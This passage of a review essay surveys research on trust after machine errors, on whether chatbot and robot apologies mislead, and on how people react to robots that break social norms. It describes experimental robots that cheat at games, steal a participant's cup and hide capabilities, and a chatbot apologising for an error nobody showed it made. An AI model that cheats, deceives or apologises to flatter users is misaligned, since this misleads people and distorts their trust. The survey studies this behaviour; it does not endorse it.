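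Several direct comparisons find that people are more lenient towards machines. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) found that errors by humans provoked stronger negative emotions among 250 people than errors by AI, whether the errors were minor or serious. The difference was clearest among people who saw AI as having less "experience" than humans, a term that usually means the capacity to feel in research on how people perceive minds. Texas McCombs' *Sorry, Siri* describes ten studies with 2,999 participants in which algorithms' errors generally damaged a company's reputation less than human errors did. After reading about a costly mistake at an investment firm, participants rated the firm 4.55 on a scale from 0 to 7 if an algorithm was responsible and 3.63 if a person was. They also held the firm less responsible for the algorithm's error.

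The comparison closest to ordinary teamwork comes from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026). Forty people aged 18 to 27 built block structures with guidance from a teammate, who was a humanlike robot for half of them and a person working for the experimenter for the other half. In the second round, the teammate made a deliberate mistake that led participants to build the wrong figure. The teammate later apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

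| Average rating | Teammate | Before the mistake | After the mistake | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Overall trust | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Willingness to rely | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
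| Willingness to rely | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Guo's statistical model estimated that overall trust fell by 1.29 points for the human and only 0.34 for the robot, although she had expected the robot's mistake to reduce trust more. On its face, this is strong evidence against the claim that people hold machines to a harsher standard.

The separate ratings are less dramatic. If people believe machines should be perfect, that should show most clearly in ratings of competence, but these fell by about the same amount for both teammates. The robot's overall score held up largely because participants' ratings of its benevolence rose by more than a point between the first and second measurements, even though it had just misled them. They had initially rated it far less benevolent than the human, and perhaps they warmed to it as they spent time with it.

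Willingness to rely on the teammate fell to almost exactly the same level for the human and the robot, then recovered more for the human. Guo treats this as weaker recovery for the robot, but willingness to rely on the robot had started lower, and it ended slightly above its starting level while willingness to rely on the human ended below. Participants seem to have returned to being somewhat cautious about the robot, as they were before it did anything wrong. Since every participant received the repair attempt, the study can't show how much trust would have returned without one.

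### Why the results disagree

The type of task explains some of the conflict. In the *AI and Society* study, reliance on the AI fell further when it misjudged weight than when it misjudged attractiveness, presumably because people expect a machine to be good at measuring things. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports that people are more averse to algorithms on subjective tasks. Both findings can be true, because people can be reluctant to consult a machine about attractiveness and still lose more trust when it gets a weight wrong, since they trusted it more on weight to begin with. But the type of task can't be the whole explanation, because people were also more lenient towards the investment firm when an algorithm had made the mistake, and investing is hardly a matter of taste.

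Differences in what the researchers measured explain more. The harsher results mostly concern whether people will use the machine's advice again, while the lenient ones concern how upset people are or how much they blame the company. Someone may be less angry with a broken lift than with an unhelpful colleague and still take the stairs. The *AI and Society* study found, within the same experiments, a larger drop in reliance for the AI but no matching difference in confidence. Measures can also give different results when no human is compared with the machine. TU Dortmund reports an experiment with 261 people in which human-like repairs and technical explanations restored stated trust about equally after a chatbot failed, but more people kept using the chatbot after the explanations. Still, Dietvorst and colleagues found lower stated confidence as well as lower use, so the choice of measure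 doesn't fully explain the conflicting results.

The evidence on appearance is mixed. Kim and Song found that changing appearance reversed which apology worked better, and Texas McCombs reports that consumers were more forgiving of a nameless algorithm than of one that seemed human. Wang and colleagues found no difference between a humanoid robot receptionist and a plainer one, but their participants saw only a still picture, which may have been too weak a cue.

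Almost all of these failures were performance errors, such as a bad forecast, a missing booking or wrong building instructions. The expectation that machines will be consistent applies naturally to such errors, but much less to unfair treatment. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which more than 6,000 participants could give up their own money to punish unfair treatment. They punished unfair machines just as often as unfair people. Like the players who froze Echo's ship after it broke its promise, they accepted a loss to take revenge on something that couldn't feel it. People may therefore hold machines to a different standard for competence but not for fairness.

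## The case that a machine's apology misleads

The first two views differ on how people react when a machine apologises. The third concerns whether that reaction makes sense. If a machine can't regret anything, someone who trusts it again because it said sorry may have made a mistake, and an experiment that counts the recovered trust as a success may be counting a mistake as a success.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that apologies from chatbots built on language models mislead. In one of their examples, from October 2024, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an answer it gave "the other day" was wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that, understood the frustration and wanted to help make things right, but it had to ask what the topic had been. Nothing in the conversation showed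 that it had made a mistake.

### What a full apology contains

Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which is the weightiest and most formal kind. Smith lists twelve typical features. Six concern what the apology conveys, one concerns its delivery, and five concern the person apologising:

- The apology acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, names the real harms rather than some lesser ones, identifies the moral principles that made them wrong, recognises the victim as a moral agent, and conveys unconditional regret.
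- It reaches the victim, not just a third party.
- The person apologising is the one responsible, shares the principles at issue, commits to reform and redress, means what they say, and feels appropriate emotions, such as guilt and sorrow.

A language model can write sentences that match everything in the first group. The third group is harder because it depends on facts about the speaker, which wording can't supply. Magnus and colleagues therefore class chatbot apologies as rote apologies, like a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. The recording acknowledges the delay and reaches the caller, but it does little else. A chatbot's wording fits the occasion better, but they argue that there is no feeling behind it.

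Smith offers his list as an ideal, and Magnus and colleagues accept that a genuine apology can lack several of the features. Someone who spills a colleague's coffee and says "Sorry, my fault" has apologised without identifying any moral principle. Falling short of the list therefore shows only that chatbots don't make ideal apologies, and Magnus and colleagues need further arguments to show that chatbots can't apologise at all.

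### Apologising as an act

One of these arguments starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that saying "I apologise" does something, whereas saying "The train is late" only reports something. An umpire's call also does something, but a spectator who shouts the same word doesn't make the call, because the spectator lacks the standing. Similarly, a chatbot that could make true statements might still lack the agency and standing to apologise.

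But standing doesn't always depend on what someone thinks or feels. An umpire's call counts because of the rules of the game, whatever the umpire is thinking. Companies apologise too, though they don't feel guilt in the way a person does. A hospital could presumably authorise its delivery robot to apologise on its behalf, just as it could authorise a receptionist. The robot would then be delivering the hospital's apology, not making its own.

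Magnus and colleagues also rely on the premise that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. They quote Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent or in any model of the world. They acknowledge the opposing view of Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who argued in 2024 that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus and colleagues reply mainly that they are "less sanguine".

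This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Bender and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT's release, and today's agents do much more than produce text. If an agent finds that it cancelled the wrong booking and restores it, it is tracking facts and pursuing a goal, at least in a functional sense. Whether that amounts to having beliefs and intentions depends on what those require, which philosophers dispute.

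Even if that argument fails, one can still argue that an apology requires beliefs about oneself, and that a chatbot doesn't gain these by repeating other people's first-person sentences. When a friend says "I am angry", you learn that your friend is angry, not that you are. That seems right about repetition, but a model might come to represent itself in some other way. An agent with a log of its own actions may be able to distinguish the files it deleted from those the user deleted. Its statement "I deleted your file" would then be about the agent itself, although it still wouldn't show regret.

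The last requirement is moral agency. Accepting an apology presupposes that the other party is accountable and can commit to behaving better. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't make the plans or cultivate the long-term relationships that this requires, partly because many of them have no memory of past conversations, although they admit that some can remember them. They also argue that if a chatbot's behavior later improved, this wouldn't show that its apology had expressed a change of heart.

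A more damaging objection is that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did this might be being deferential or smoothing things over, but wouldn't be sincerely apologising. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of belief, and researchers can test it by making false complaints.

### What users learn by playing along

Perhaps users know all this and play along. The philosopher Fintan Mallory defends chatbots' statements this way. If a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, neither of you has to believe there is a hunter in the sky. The pretence still directs you to real stars. Similarly, if a chatbot produces the sentence "The museum closes at five," you can treat it as if someone had asserted it and learn when the museum closes.

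Magnus and colleagues argue that this defence doesn't extend to apologies. A user who pretends that a chatbot is sorry is only imagining something about it, like a child pretending that a couch is a fire engine. Such pretence is interesting for the imagined story, not for anything it reveals about the world.

They concede that this could change. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, users could learn something about the situation from its apologies. A better chatbot might also credibly signal that it would avoid similar errors. It still wouldn't feel remorse, but they accept that the benefits of elaborate apologies could then outweigh the risk of misleading people.

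Probability theory gives an exact version of this condition. An apology is evidence of a mistake only to the extent that the following ratio is greater than 1:

P(apology | mistake) / P(apology | no mistake)

Suppose a user complains about a chatbot's answer, thinking there is an even chance that it is wrong. If the chatbot apologises after 95 percent of complaints, whether or not they are justified, the user should still think the chance is even after an apology. If it apologises after 90 percent of justified complaints and 10 percent of unjustified ones, an apology raises the odds of a mistake to nine to one. Likewise, "I'll be more careful next time" is informative only if agents that say it are more likely to improve than those that don't.

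The argument also doesn't account for how much ordinary information an apology can contain. The user can check both statements in "I cancelled the wrong booking, and I've now restored it." Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that treating a chatbot's statements as assertions is useful, so their objection applies mainly to the expression of remorse.

Users seem to value the informative part of an apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a study by the same three philosophers with researchers at IBM and elsewhere, compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. The 162 participants generally preferred the explanatory ones, but when the chatbot's error involved bias, they sometimes preferred an empathic apology. A biased answer is closer to a norm violation than a factual slip is, so people may most want sympathy from a chatbot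 when its lack of feeling matters most.

### Who should be apologising

An apology can also mislead people about who is to blame. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) defines an apology as admitting that you did the act, that it was wrong, and that you are responsible for it. Admitting the act but not the responsibility is an excuse, and admitting the act but not that it was wrong is a justification. "I'm sorry you had a bad day" only expresses sympathy. Copilot's "sorry to hear that" seems closer to sympathy than to an apology.

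Kureha worries that, because robots can't currently be responsible for what they do, a robot that accepts responsibility draws attention away from the people who are responsible. He gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that spread hate speech in 2016 after users maliciously prompted it. Microsoft apologised and admitted that it hadn't tested the system well enough against this kind of abuse. If Tay had apologised instead, the public might have heard less about the inadequate testing.

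The same problem would arise if the delivery robot in the hospital corridor pushed past the visitor on crutches because the hospital had set it to put punctuality first. Its apology and promise to be more careful would suggest that it had been careless and could decide to do better. The visitor would then see no reason to complain to the hospital, which is the only one able to change the setting.

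The evidence that apologies shift blame in this way is thin. Kureha cites studies in which people held robots partly responsible for the robots' behaviour, and he thinks it plausible that an apology encourages this. He also describes Erica, a humanlike android that apologises when it fails to recognise speech and, if the problem continues, asks the user to speak more clearly. Erica's designers wanted the robot to accept some responsibility for the breakdown by apologising, so that the user would accept some too and keep cooperating. Their intention doesn't show whom users blamed.

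It also doesn't help much if people treat robots like characters in a film. Kureha cites research in which people were reluctant to attribute feelings to robots but more willing to attribute self-control and moral understanding to them. Someone could therefore know that a robot feels no regret and still blame it instead of its manufacturer.

He concludes that an apology like Erica's is acceptable because nobody behind the robot did anything seriously wrong. People also apologise for things that may not be their fault, as the Japanese ski jumper Sara Takanashi did after she was disqualified from an Olympic event over her suit. A machine's apology is harder to justify when the people behind the machine are seriously at fault, or when the listener is likely to believe the machine is to blame, as a young child might.

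For simplicity, Kureha assumes that no person apologises alongside the robot, and he sees little reason to involve the robot if a person does apologise. But when something goes wrong, the machine is often the only one there to respond. The delivery robot could say at once that it had passed too close, and tell the visitor which hospital department was responsible and how to contact it.

### Trust that matches the machine

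Another objection is that anything that increases trust in a machine may reduce under-reliance on it but may also increase over-reliance. This objection doesn't depend on whether machines have minds or who is responsible for them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls these two problems disuse and misuse, and argues that designers should aim for appropriate reliance.

Suppose a nurse believes that a delivery robot takes trays to the right ward 95 percent of the time. She lowers her estimate to 70 percent after a wrong delivery, then raises it back to 95 percent after the robot apologizes. If the robot's actual success rate is 95 percent, the apology corrected an overreaction, but if it is 70 percent, the apology led her to replace an accurate estimate with one that is too high. A trust questionnaire would show the same recovery in both cases, and most trust-repair experiments would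 count both as successes.

People can rely on a robot too much even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people through a building, and for half of them it navigated badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot's directions. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

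The participants may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't put them in danger, or that a robot giving directions in an emergency must know something they didn't. The main experiment also compared good and bad guidance rather than apology and silence, so it doesn't show that apologies cause overtrust. An earlier study by Robinette's group is more relevant. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in that study followed a robot that had performed poorly and apologised after a delay almost as often as one that had performed well throughout. The apology led them to largely disregard the robot's earlier failure.

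Harland and colleagues also summarise a 2020 theory by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, who argue that machines should help calibrate people's trust throughout a working relationship. On this theory, a relationship builds up goodwill that later events can draw on. A machine that restored trust it didn't deserve would be using this goodwill badly, since it would probably lose more of it at the next failure.

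The best response to a failure may be different when the goal is to calibrate trust rather than restore it. Harland and colleagues report an experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay in which robots that blamed the user were poor at restoring trust but reduced overtrust and inappropriate compliance. The result doesn't justify blaming users, but it shows that a strategy can fail to repair trust and still have a useful effect on reliance.

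It may also be difficult to lower people's trust on purpose. In a 2022 experiment by Jensen and Khan, which Harland and colleagues also describe, an agent warned participants that its performance was getting worse. The warning led them to rate its integrity more highly, but most of them also expected it to do better in future, more than in any other group. The agent's performance had stayed the same throughout, so both the warning and the expectation were inaccurate. Participants seem to have taken the admission of weakness as a sign that the agent would improve.

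### Apology as a way of realigning

Harland and colleagues defend machine apologies, arguing that they can bring a system and its user back into line with each other. Their review covers 85 works from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by AI systems, and 66 of these report research with human participants. They distinguish three functions of an apology. The affective function soothes the offended person. The regulatory function brings the offender's behaviour back into line with that person's expectations, and the informative function brings those expectations into line with the offender's actual behaviour.

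The informative function of an apology is roughly what advocates of calibrated trust want. An agent that says "I'm sorry, I can't reliably read handwritten dates" gives the user a reason to trust it less, but only with handwritten dates. If the agent said nothing, the user would have to guess what went wrong.

Harland and colleagues also argue that, to apologise properly without a prompt, a system has to detect that it has caused offence, work out which of its actions was responsible, explain why it acted that way, and change what it does in future. None of these abilities requires guilt or sorrow, and engineers can test for all of them. Together they provide something like a specification for what Magnus and colleagues concede, because an apology from a system with all four would depend on a real fault and would predict a change in behaviour.

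Some of the same researchers had built a simple version in 2023. Their agent learns by trial and error, tracking the side effects of its actions and watching for signs that the user is upset. When it finds a likely cause of the upset, it apologises and attaches a larger penalty to that behaviour, which makes a repeat less likely. The apology and the change in behaviour come from the same calculation. So far, they have tested it only with simulated users in a small, predictable environment.

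Most of the other systems in the review had no such abilities. Harland and colleagues point out that the scripted or secretly operated robots in live experiments often seemed more aware of their situation than real robots were. They were also unsure how far chatbots such as ChatGPT had the four abilities. Their defence therefore supports apologies from systems that could exist, but only some of the apologies people receive now.

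Their reply to Kureha is less convincing. They present him as holding that robot apologies are impermissible, but that is the objection he starts from, not his conclusion. They then argue that advanced AI systems create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody controls the system closely enough to be responsible for what it does. But if nobody is responsible, a machine that accepts responsibility is still saying something false. Kureha also argues that when it is unclear which person is to blame, the organisation behind the machine should accept responsibility. A company that deploys an agent can pay for a cancelled booking even if none of its employees could have predicted the cancellation.

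Both sides value an apology that accurately reports a fault and leads to a change, and Harland and colleagues accept that soothing people without informing them can produce overtrust. The two sides disagree about the value of the word "sorry" itself. In an experiment by Kraus and colleagues that the review describes, people reported more trust after a message like "Sorry, an error occurred" than after "An error occurred". Other comparisons in the review found no clear benefit from the word. When it does increase trust, it gives people no more information about the error, and the added trust helps them only if they trusted the machine too little beforehand.

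## How people react when a robot breaks a social norm

Trust repair matters only when a norm violation has done damage, and the damage varies widely. People get angry and argue with a robot that cheats against them in a game, but they mostly laugh when a robot swears. Much of the evidence comes from games, where everybody knows the rules and a robot can break them without hurting anyone.

### Cheating at rock-paper-scissors

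In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale University had a humanoid robot called Nico play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each participant. Hart, one of her co-authors, describes three versions of the game in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In the first, the robot played fairly. In the second, it declared itself the winner in three rounds that it had lost or tied. In the third, it made the same false announcement and changed its hand to the winning symbol.

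People thought the robot that announced a false result was malfunctioning and the one that changed its hand was cheating. They also became more engaged with the robot that changed its hand and were more inclined to see it as an agent, meaning something that acts on its own intentions. Both robots claimed wins they hadn't earned. People probably reacted differently because a bad camera could explain a wrong announcement, while a robot that switches from rock to paper after seeing the other player's hand seems to know that it is losing.

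*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) tested whether other norm violations have the same effect. Eighty people from around Yale each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot, NAO, controlled by an experimenter outside the room. Between rounds 11 and 20, the robot did something unusual the first two times it lost. With one group of 20, it changed its hand and announced, "Yes, I win!" With the others, depending on the group, it swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or said it needed to stretch its hand and then did so. The stretching group was the control, and it also guards against the possibility that any odd hand movement would get people talking.

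Swearing, insults and cheating by the robot all provoked more visible emotion than stretching did. Players who heard swearing or an insult were more likely to look amused, while those whose robot cheated were more likely to look angry, confused or surprised.

| What the robot did | Average share of a player's words spoken in the two unusual rounds |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 35.5% |
| Insulted the player | 15.1% |
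| Swore | 10.1% |
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |

Players whose robot cheated did more than a third of their talking in those two rounds, which made up 6.7 percent of the 30-round game. Players in the stretching group talked about as much in those rounds as in any others.

After the game, players described the robot in their own words. Two coders who didn't know which version each player had seen judged from these answers whether the player treated the robot as an agent. Only the cheating group did so reliably more often than the stretching group. One player complained of the robot's "smug attitude". The cheating group also rated the robot less honest and less fair than each of the other groups did.

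The experiment doesn't establish that only cheating had an effect, though. Cheating differed reliably from stretching, but it didn't differ reliably from insulting on either the word count or the descriptions. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect of insults.

### Why cheating stands out

Yasuda and colleagues discuss three explanations. People may have evolved a "cheating detector" that protects them from exploitation and makes them quick to see a cheater as an agent. They may instead have a general tendency to blame bad outcomes on someone else, in which case unfairly losing a round would be enough to trigger it. Or any norm violation may suggest a mind. For example, putting a wrapper in a bin needs no explanation, but when someone drops it on the floor, people assume that person is lazy or doesn't care.

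The last explanation fits the results worst, since swearing and insults break norms too. Yasuda and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Alexandru Litoiu and others in 2015, in which a robot changed its hand to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win. Cheating to lose is just as strange, so strangeness can't be the whole explanation. However, a cheating detector and a tendency to blame others for losses would both produce this result.

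People may also talk to a cheating robot simply because they have something to argue about. A player who has lost a round unfairly can object and demand it back, but there isn't much to say to a robot that has just sworn. The robot also used exactly the same words both times it swore or delivered its insult, which Yasuda and colleagues suspect made those lines less surprising and more robotic.

Outside games, norm violations can make a robot seem less like an agent. *Perceived Agency Changes Trust in Robots* (Frazier) found that people attributed more agency to a robot that followed norms than to one that broke them, and trusted it more. In another study, people who watched videos of a robot jumping a queue, littering or behaving badly in a lift tended to dismiss the violations as unintentional or implausible. A robot that drops litter gains nothing by it and may look broken. Perhaps people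 attribute a mind to a robot that breaks a norm mainly when the robot obviously benefits.

### Four violations in a scavenger hunt

*Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment on norm violations and trust. The team ran it at the University of Waterloo in Canada with 62 people, but lost two people's data to technical problems, which left 30 in each of two groups. Lawrence's master's thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (2023), gives the detailed results of the same experiment.

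Each participant competed against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, to find household objects hidden around a laboratory. The two alternated, with five turns each. The researchers told participants that every object they found was worth $2, but paid everyone the same amount. They also asked participants to keep their voices down because another team nearby was supposedly doing noise-sensitive work.

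In the control group, Fetch kept to the rules and gave up when it couldn't reach or find an object. In the other group, it played its first turn normally and then broke a norm in each of the remaining four:

- It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile", which also carried a note asking people not to move them.
- It ran out of time and kept searching through half of the participant's turn.
- It found an object and made a loud, disruptive noise.
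- It took a red cup from the participant's bin, said "Don't mind if I do, haha", and put the cup in its own. This cost the participant $2 and often the game.

The effect sizes in this table follow from the averages and spreads that Lawrence reports.

| Questionnaire score (possible range) | Fetch followed norms | Fetch broke norms | Effect size | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, as intention to rely on the robot (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.52 | Yes (p = 0.046) |
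| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.81 | Yes (p = 0.0025) |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.53 | Yes (p = 0.042) |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.35 | No (p = 0.18) |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.02 | No (p = 0.93) |
| General user experience (8–40) | 30.45 | 28.97 | 0.33 | No (p = 0.20) |

The effect on discomfort is the most convincing. The p-values for trust and enjoyment are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with six scores to compare, one such result could easily be due to chance. The summary of the 2025 article lists competence among the scores that fell, but the thesis found no reliable difference in it. Lawrence suggests that Fetch's spoken remarks made the violations look deliberate rather than clumsy, and that breaking the rules also helped it find objects and win.

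The game's outcome also complicates the other results. Participants usually beat the well-behaved Fetch, which could find at most three objects, while the Fetch that broke norms often won by one. Losing may therefore explain some of the drop in enjoyment, and perhaps some of the drop in trust. A third group that lost to an honest robot would have helped to separate the effect of losing from the effect of the norm violation.

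Participants also rated how serious each violation was. All four averaged above the midpoint of a 7-point scale, but only the noise and the theft were reliably above it. Ratings rose with each successive violation. Because the order was the same for everyone, people may have been reacting to the build-up or remembering the latest offence best. The overrun and the theft bothered people most, presumably because both affected their own chances. One participant wrote, "I felt very annoyed because he took my cup, made fun of me", but others found the theft funny.

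In the video recordings, participants whose robot broke norms talked more and showed more anger, surprise and amusement than the control group, but they didn't move around more.

The researchers also fitted sensors to participants' hands. Skin conductance rises briefly when sweat glands become more active, so more peaks in ten seconds indicate more arousal. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall as arousal rises. For comparison, each participant first spent four minutes reading a story and four minutes playing the fast tablet game *Fruit Ninja*.

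Skin conductance peaked more often during all four violations than during reading, and for three of them the rate didn't differ reliably from the rate during *Fruit Ninja*. In the control group, the rate during Fetch's turns was similar to that during reading. Heart rate variability showed the same trend, but the difference between the violations and reading wasn't reliable. Because of a faulty sensor and other problems, only 25 people had usable readings, 13 of whom had seen the violations. The article describes the result as elevated stress, but these sensors measure arousal, which can be just as high when people are laughing at a robot as when they are furious with it.

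### Rudeness, swearing and personal space

Swearing seems close to harmless, at least in the United States. Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025), in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, ran two online studies and one in person, with 76, 98 and 52 people. A robot made a visible mistake, such as dropping a pen, and then said nothing, said something mild like "Oops", or swore. In all three studies, people generally preferred the robot to acknowledge the mistake rather than stay silent, and whether it swore when doing so made little difference.

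The choice of swear word mattered in the first study, which tested students. They found the swearing robot funnier than the mild one and felt closer to it, but they also liked it less and felt less comfortable with it. Both drawbacks came largely from one religious curse. When Shippy and colleagues left out the scenario that contained it, the two robots no longer differed on either measure. These students were fairly comfortable with profanity in daily life, and the robot swore about its own mistake rather than at anyone.

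Rudeness towards a person is worse, although context can soften people's reactions. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) describes how people reacted to acted-out service encounters. They judged impolite robots negatively overall, but less so if the human in the scene had also been rude, perhaps because they thought a rude customer deserved it. Even so, they found the scene in which both were rude the most uncomfortable.

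There is less evidence on personal space, and it is less consistent. In the navigation experiment that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, coming too close reduced trust more than clumsy driving did. Lawrence reviews research in which people expected robots not to block their way or interrupt their conversations. Lawrence also cites a 2021 experiment on personal space as a reason to expect that violations would make a robot seem less competent.

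But the same review describes a study in which breaking a related norm helped. People generally expect a robot to let them approach first, yet when a robot approached first, participants felt more positive and found it more natural and friendly. A robot that approaches someone to greet them is at least responding to them, whereas the hospital delivery robot pushed past the visitor on crutches as if she weren't there. How people react to a robot's approach probably depends on more than distance.

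### Holding a robot morally accountable

*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (2021) points out that blaming a robot vacuum cleaner for a dirty floor would seem absurd. People are less sure whether to blame a robot that talks to them and then treats them unfairly.

In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues tested whether people hold a robot accountable for harm it causes. Forty students each played a game for a $20 prize, and a humanoid robot called Robovie wrongly told them they hadn't done well enough to win. In interviews afterwards, 65 percent held Robovie at least partly accountable. On average, the students held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. Robovie's miscount would normally be a performance error, but it also denied the students a prize they had earned.

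*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) compared a cheating robot with a cheating person. Online participants watched videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they can't see. In one video a player followed the rules, and in another the same player secretly moved a ship out of the way of a shot and called it a miss. The player was a human for 87 participants and a NAO robot for the other 92, and everyone rated both videos.

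| Average rating out of 7 | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

Cheating reduced trustworthiness ratings by 3.50 points for the human and 3.27 for the robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that people treat machines as they treat people, and it fits the finding that people pay to punish unfair machines as often as unfair people. The other ratings fit this view less well. Cheating made the robot seem slightly cleverer and the human slightly less clever, perhaps because people don't expect a robot to think of cheating.

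Participants rated the robot's cheating as less intentional and the robot itself as more trustworthy, so Ullman and colleagues conclude that participants held it less accountable. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't ask about blame, and the difference in how much cheating raised ratings of intentionality was not statistically significant. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* supports their claim about intention. Its participants judged three out of four negative behaviours to be less intentional in a humanoid robot than in a human, with effect sizes of about 0.6.

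Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a study of how people judge robots that lie or mislead. Most participants asked about a robot that hid a capability thought this couldn't be justified, as did about half of those asked about a robot that pretended to have one. Participants tended to blame the robot's developers or owners for deceptions they found unacceptable. Kureha's worry that people blame the machine instead of its makers may therefore apply less to deception than to a robot that seems to act on its own in a game.

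### Faces and voices after a failure

*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) examined accidental violations, whereas the experiments so far relied on ones that researchers had planned. The researchers went through 201 videos from five earlier studies, in which people ordered drinks from a robot bartender, built toys with a robot, taught one to move objects or gave one directions in the street. They found 578 situations in which something went wrong, and classed 427 as norm violations and 151 as technical failures.

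The researchers used "norm violation" for any departure from how an interaction normally goes. Typical cases were a robot asking again for directions it had already acknowledged, or failing to look at the person it was talking to. These violations are less serious than cheating, but probably closer to what people will encounter in practice.

| Average number per situation | Norm violation | Technical failure |
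|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Audible laughs | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Looks at the experimenter | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Looks at the robot's head | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Sentences to the robot about the task | 0.37 | 0.24 |

People kept talking to the robot and looking at it after a norm violation, but after a technical failure they talked to it less and turned to the experimenter. The extra smiles don't necessarily mean people were enjoying themselves. Giuliani and colleagues cite a study in which 90 percent of people smiled while struggling with a web form designed to frustrate them.

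One of the study's examples goes against its averages. A man watching the robot bartender repeatedly ask his companion for the same order kept smiling and sometimes laughed. When he learned from the experimenter that the system had an error, he stopped smiling and looked at the experimenter instead, although the robot kept asking.

The differences are also less certain than the number of situations suggests. Only 137 people appear in the videos, and the statistical tests treated every situation as independent, so a few people who laugh easily could have strongly affected the results. Some of the differences may also be due to the variety of robots and tasks.

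Two later studies complicate the distinction. *Should robots display what they hear?* criticises this kind of research because researchers usually decide what counts as an error, whether or not participants noticed one. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction*, which followed children teaching a robot in a primary school, traced the trouble in their conversations to norm violations that had technical causes. The robot interrupted children or made irrelevant remarks, such as saying that 7 + 3 = 10 while a child was explaining that they needed to try again.

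### When people like the faulty robot better

A failure doesn't always make people like a robot less. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) programmed a NAO robot to make mistakes with some participants and none with others. The robot asked each person questions and then gave them building tasks with Lego bricks. People noticed the mistakes, often laughing or glancing between the robot and the bricks, but they liked the faulty robot significantly more than the other participants liked the flawless one.

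*10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research* connects this result with the pratfall effect, in which a small blunder makes a person more likeable. People may also find a robot that makes no mistakes dull, as they did the honest rock-paper-scissors player in 2010.

The finding is narrow. The robot's mistakes included both awkward conversation and technical failures, and they had no consequences for participants. Mirnig and colleagues asked people how likeable, humanlike and intelligent the robot seemed, and found a difference only in likeability. They didn't ask whether people trusted the robot or would rely on it, and people can like a clumsy robot without trusting it with a task.

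Other research suggests that even if errors make a robot more charming, they don't make people trust it more. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, which concerns robots that take the wrong action, cites earlier work in which people had less trust in a robot's reliability after it made errors. In the scavenger hunt, warmth stayed the same while trust fell, which also suggests that one can change without the other. The two experiments used different robots, tasks and questions, so they can't show whether norm violations are less charming than blunders.

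### Stakes, acquaintance and bystanders

Most of these experiments involved one short session with an unfamiliar robot, often in a competitive game. In the main cheating and scavenger-hunt studies, participants were about 23 years old on average and came from around a university. Competition may matter most, because some people half expect an opponent to cheat or enjoy the drama when it does, and those reasons don't apply to a robot that helps someone bathe.

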